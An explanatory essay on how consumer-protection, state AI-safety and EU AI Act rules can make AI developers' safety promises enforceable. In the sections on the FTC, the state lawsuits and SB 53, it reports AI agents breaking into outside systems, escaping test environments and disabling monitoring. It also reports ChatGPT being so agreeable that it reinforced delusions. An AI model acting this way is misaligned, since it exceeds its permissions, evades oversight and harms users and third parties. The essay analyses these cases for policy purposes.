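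## How law can make safety promises enforceable

The auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI can report a broken promise, but they can't fine a company or order it to change. Governments can do both, and they are using old laws against deception and public danger as well as new laws written for AI developers.

| Law | What a company must do | Who can act | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
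|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each breach of it | Investigation under way |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
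| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal requests for information |
| State consumer and nuisance laws | Not mislead or endanger residents | State attorneys general | Varies, with $2,500 per violation sought in California | Ten states suing OpenAI |

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data.

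Some AI safety promises fit this test better than others. If a company tells customers that it monitors every test and it doesn't, it has made a false statement about the present, which is the easiest kind to challenge. A promise to pause is harder to challenge because a company can make it sincerely and later change its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after dropping it. Anthropic announced the end of its general pause commitment, so a case over that change would probably fail. The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who use chatbots for everyday tasks have never read the developers' safety policies.

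The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and made the investigation public on September 30. A senior official described an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026). On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not announced legal action against either company.

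Asking for both marketing materials and incident records lets the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The agency might also learn from METR's files what the companies removed from public reports. But if evaluators' files often end up with the government, companies may show evaluators less.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argues that records of the incidents show agents following instructions, not acting on their own, and that companies should answer for the harm. He is only partly right, because OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking benchmark, not to attack Hugging Face. But a developer that runs such a test with the filters off has a weak excuse whether or not its agents followed instructions.

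### State laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers," companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish, implement and follow a safety framework, though no state official has to approve it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. A company that makes a significant change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

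Other duties apply whatever companies have promised. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so Google's explanation for its late Gemini report in 2025, that the release was only experimental, would probably not excuse the delay now. Companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

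The rules on reporting incidents are weaker than they look. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The other qualifying events are:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
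- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report either one to California. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to events that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an amount OpenAI took in about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

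SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents when they report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway. This would help some researchers in disputes like the one at OpenAI, but the provision does not protect employees for reporting a danger to outside evaluators such as METR.

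The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred companies from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the final version drops the ban. The changes also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

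The final text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of California's law, including its narrow definition of an incident. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they have good reason to believe one happened. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must register with this office by filing a statement of who owns the company and paying a share of the office's costs. The office doesn't have to judge the model safe.

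### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," which are risks of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. These developers must do this even if they have made no safety promises. Developers of less advanced general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

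The Code of Practice details how a company can meet these duties. Companies may decline to sign it but must then show by other means that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission, the EU's executive body, must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Developers of open-weight models must also meet the safety duties if their models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

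The duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, delayed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028.

The Commission first used its new powers on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It asked some leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, but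 the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information.

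Any case could depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. Under the official's reading, the Act would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but a developer would learn whether the law applied to a test only after the test had gone wrong. Lawmakers could avoid this by explicitly covering the internal use of advanced models, as California and New York do.

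### States take OpenAI to court

Attorneys general can also sue under laws that predate modern AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each in its own courts. These eight cases are mainly about how ChatGPT treats its users. The states allege that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe, including for children, but designed it to be so agreeable that it reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm and violence. They argue that this deceived consumers and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public's health or safety.

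The eight US states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are "aligned with human values" (Reuters story carried by Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). A judge would struggle to enforce such an order, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, that it has added protections for young users, and that it would work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

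California's case is closer to the promises AI companies make about severe risks. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable." His office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents. The office also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

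OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. His objection has some basis, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's assurances are true. No court has yet tested the allegations.

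Bonta wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $2.5 billion if a misleading statement counted once for each of a million Californians.

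A nuisance claim does not depend on a broken promise, so a company can't avoid one by promising nothing. Bonta supports the deception claim partly with OpenAI's own disclosures, including that its agents had disabled monitoring, so companies that watch this case may decide to publish less about their failures. SB 53 reduces this problem by keeping incident reports confidential, but that also means the public learns less.

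### The federal effort to block state laws

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order meant to take AI regulation away from the states. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. But a president can't override a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

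The order has not stopped the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later (PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). In October 2026 Trump was still complaining about a patchwork of state rules, while Kansas' attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath" (The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). Kobach and most of the other attorneys general who sued that month are Republicans, which suggests blocking the states would be unpopular in Trump's own party too.

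Congress could still override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The lawsuits might survive a ban on AI-specific rules because they rest on general consumer and nuisance law. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own.

### If promises become enforceable, companies may promise less

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework gives the company a reason to write a weaker one. For example, it could replace "We will not release the model until outside testers fail to break its filters" with "We will consider appropriate safeguards," which is almost impossible to violate. California requires a framework to describe how the company deals with ten subjects, but sets no minimum standard for most of them.

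Anthropic may be an example. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, it can argue that it has not violated the framework the law requires. California could reply that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, because the law defines one by its contents, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Either way, the ban on misleading statements applies to both documents.

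Keeping Anthropic's voluntary safety policy separate from its SB 53 compliance document limits what California can easily enforce, but it is weaker evidence that the law made Anthropic promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the reasons it gave would have existed without the law. The separation may even help the voluntary policy stay ambitious, because the company's lawyers have less reason to weaken it.

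California's fines are also too small to explain much about how companies behave. If a company thought it had a 20% chance of breaking a promise and paying the full $1 million, the expected cost would be $200,000. Bad publicity and a long lawsuit would probably worry it more. A larger fine would make companies more likely to keep their promises, but it would also make vague promises more attractive.

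Minimum duties are the best answer to this problem. A company can't escape California's reporting rules by writing a vague framework, and the EU requires it to reduce systemic risks whatever its framework contains. The evidence so far is mixed. Several developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some weakened their promises to pause.

### Why self-regulation needs a credible penalty

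In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom, where most cases should end, by persuading a company to fix a problem. If the company refuses, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking its license. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

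Some companies want to behave well, and heavy punishment for an honest mistake can make them defensive. Others comply only when breaking the rules would be worse for them than complying. A regulator often can't tell them apart in advance, so it starts with persuasion and sees how the company responds. Persuasion works better when the company knows that tougher penalties will follow if it doesn't cooperate. The nuclear industry's standards body, for example, was more persuasive because it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

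The EU has most of the levels of such a pyramid. The European Commission describes discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice." If these are not enough, it can demand information, examine a model, require safeguards and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The United States has fewer measures between the mildest and the most severe. California's largest fine is trivial for a leading developer, while the export control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off two models overnight. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with only a drastic penalty may be weak, because companies know the regulator will rarely dare to use it.

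An invented example shows how much the middle matters. Suppose a safeguard would delay a new model by a month and cost the developer $200 million. A certain fine of $1 million would not change its decision. On annual revenue of $27 billion, roughly OpenAI's rate in mid-2026, the EU's maximum fine would be about $800 million. If the company cared only about money, it would wait for the safeguard whenever it thought the chance of paying that fine was above 25%:

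$200 million ÷ $800 million = 25%

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine, and a regulator that learns of incidents only from newspapers will miss some. The EU has opened channels for employees to report violations of its AI Act and for businesses that build on a model to complain about its developer. A tutoring company, for example, could file a complaint if its model supplier broke the Act's rules.

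Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation," in which each company writes rules suited to its own business, a public agency approves them, and the government punishes violations. California and New York have adopted this idea without the approval step. If an agency could reject a vague framework, it would be much harder for companies to promise less.

### The case against more law

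The strongest practical objection is that laws move too slowly. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 to take effect 18 months later, while developers now release new models within weeks of each other. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. A law can keep up better if it sets the goal and lets an expert agency update the details.

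Governments also know less about these models than the companies do. New York has assigned oversight to a department whose main experience is with banks and insurers. The EU has a panel of 60 independent experts, but Virkkunen says even the developers do not always know what their agents are doing. These gaps in knowledge are a reason to be careful about detailed technical rules, and also to require better records, because neither companies nor officials can learn from incidents nobody has noticed.

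The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to the American laws, because both reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but the main civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. The revenue threshold spares startups but may miss a small company with a dangerous model, and California's legislature acknowledged that it might need another law for such cases.

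Opponents also fear that regulation would help China. This is a serious argument against making American companies stop for months while Chinese ones continue, but a weak one against making them publish a framework or report an incident, which costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. Chinese companies that offer advanced models in the EU must also follow the AI Act. Enforcing it may still cause diplomatic problems, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

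### Rules for APIs and platforms themselves

Legislators could regulate the controls on a model directly, as well as what its developer publishes about them. They could require the provider of a hosted model with dangerous biology or hacking skills to:

- keep filters running for the general public;
- verify customers who want fewer refusals, and keep records of what those customers do;
- monitor its own agents at least as closely as its customers' agents;
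- act on reports of misuse within a fixed time.

Similar laws could make cloud providers identify their largest customers and make app stores retest apps after approval. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and required operators of large computing clusters to identify some customers. The governor vetoed it.

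Some direct rules already exist for narrower harms. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. On December 2, an amendment described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* began to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Such a ban would have given European regulators a specific rule to enforce in January, when Grok was undressing people in photos.

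China regulates platforms more directly. Its rules on "deep synthesis," in force since 2023, require companies that offer AI-generated media to verify their users' identities, and require app stores to check those companies' compliance. The Chinese government also uses identity checks to control speech, which is a good reason for democracies to limit such checks to dangerous capabilities.

For catastrophic risks, California, New York and the EU largely let developers choose their own filters and identity checks. The European Commission comes closest to imposing specific controls, because Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises serious concern.

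Leaving developers some choice is sensible. A law written in 2025 might have required separate classifiers for questions and answers, a design that Anthropic replaced within a year. A better law would specify a result, such as how well the filters must withstand attacks by independent testers, and set a deadline for fixing any gap the testers find. Legislators would need a separate rule for open-weight models.
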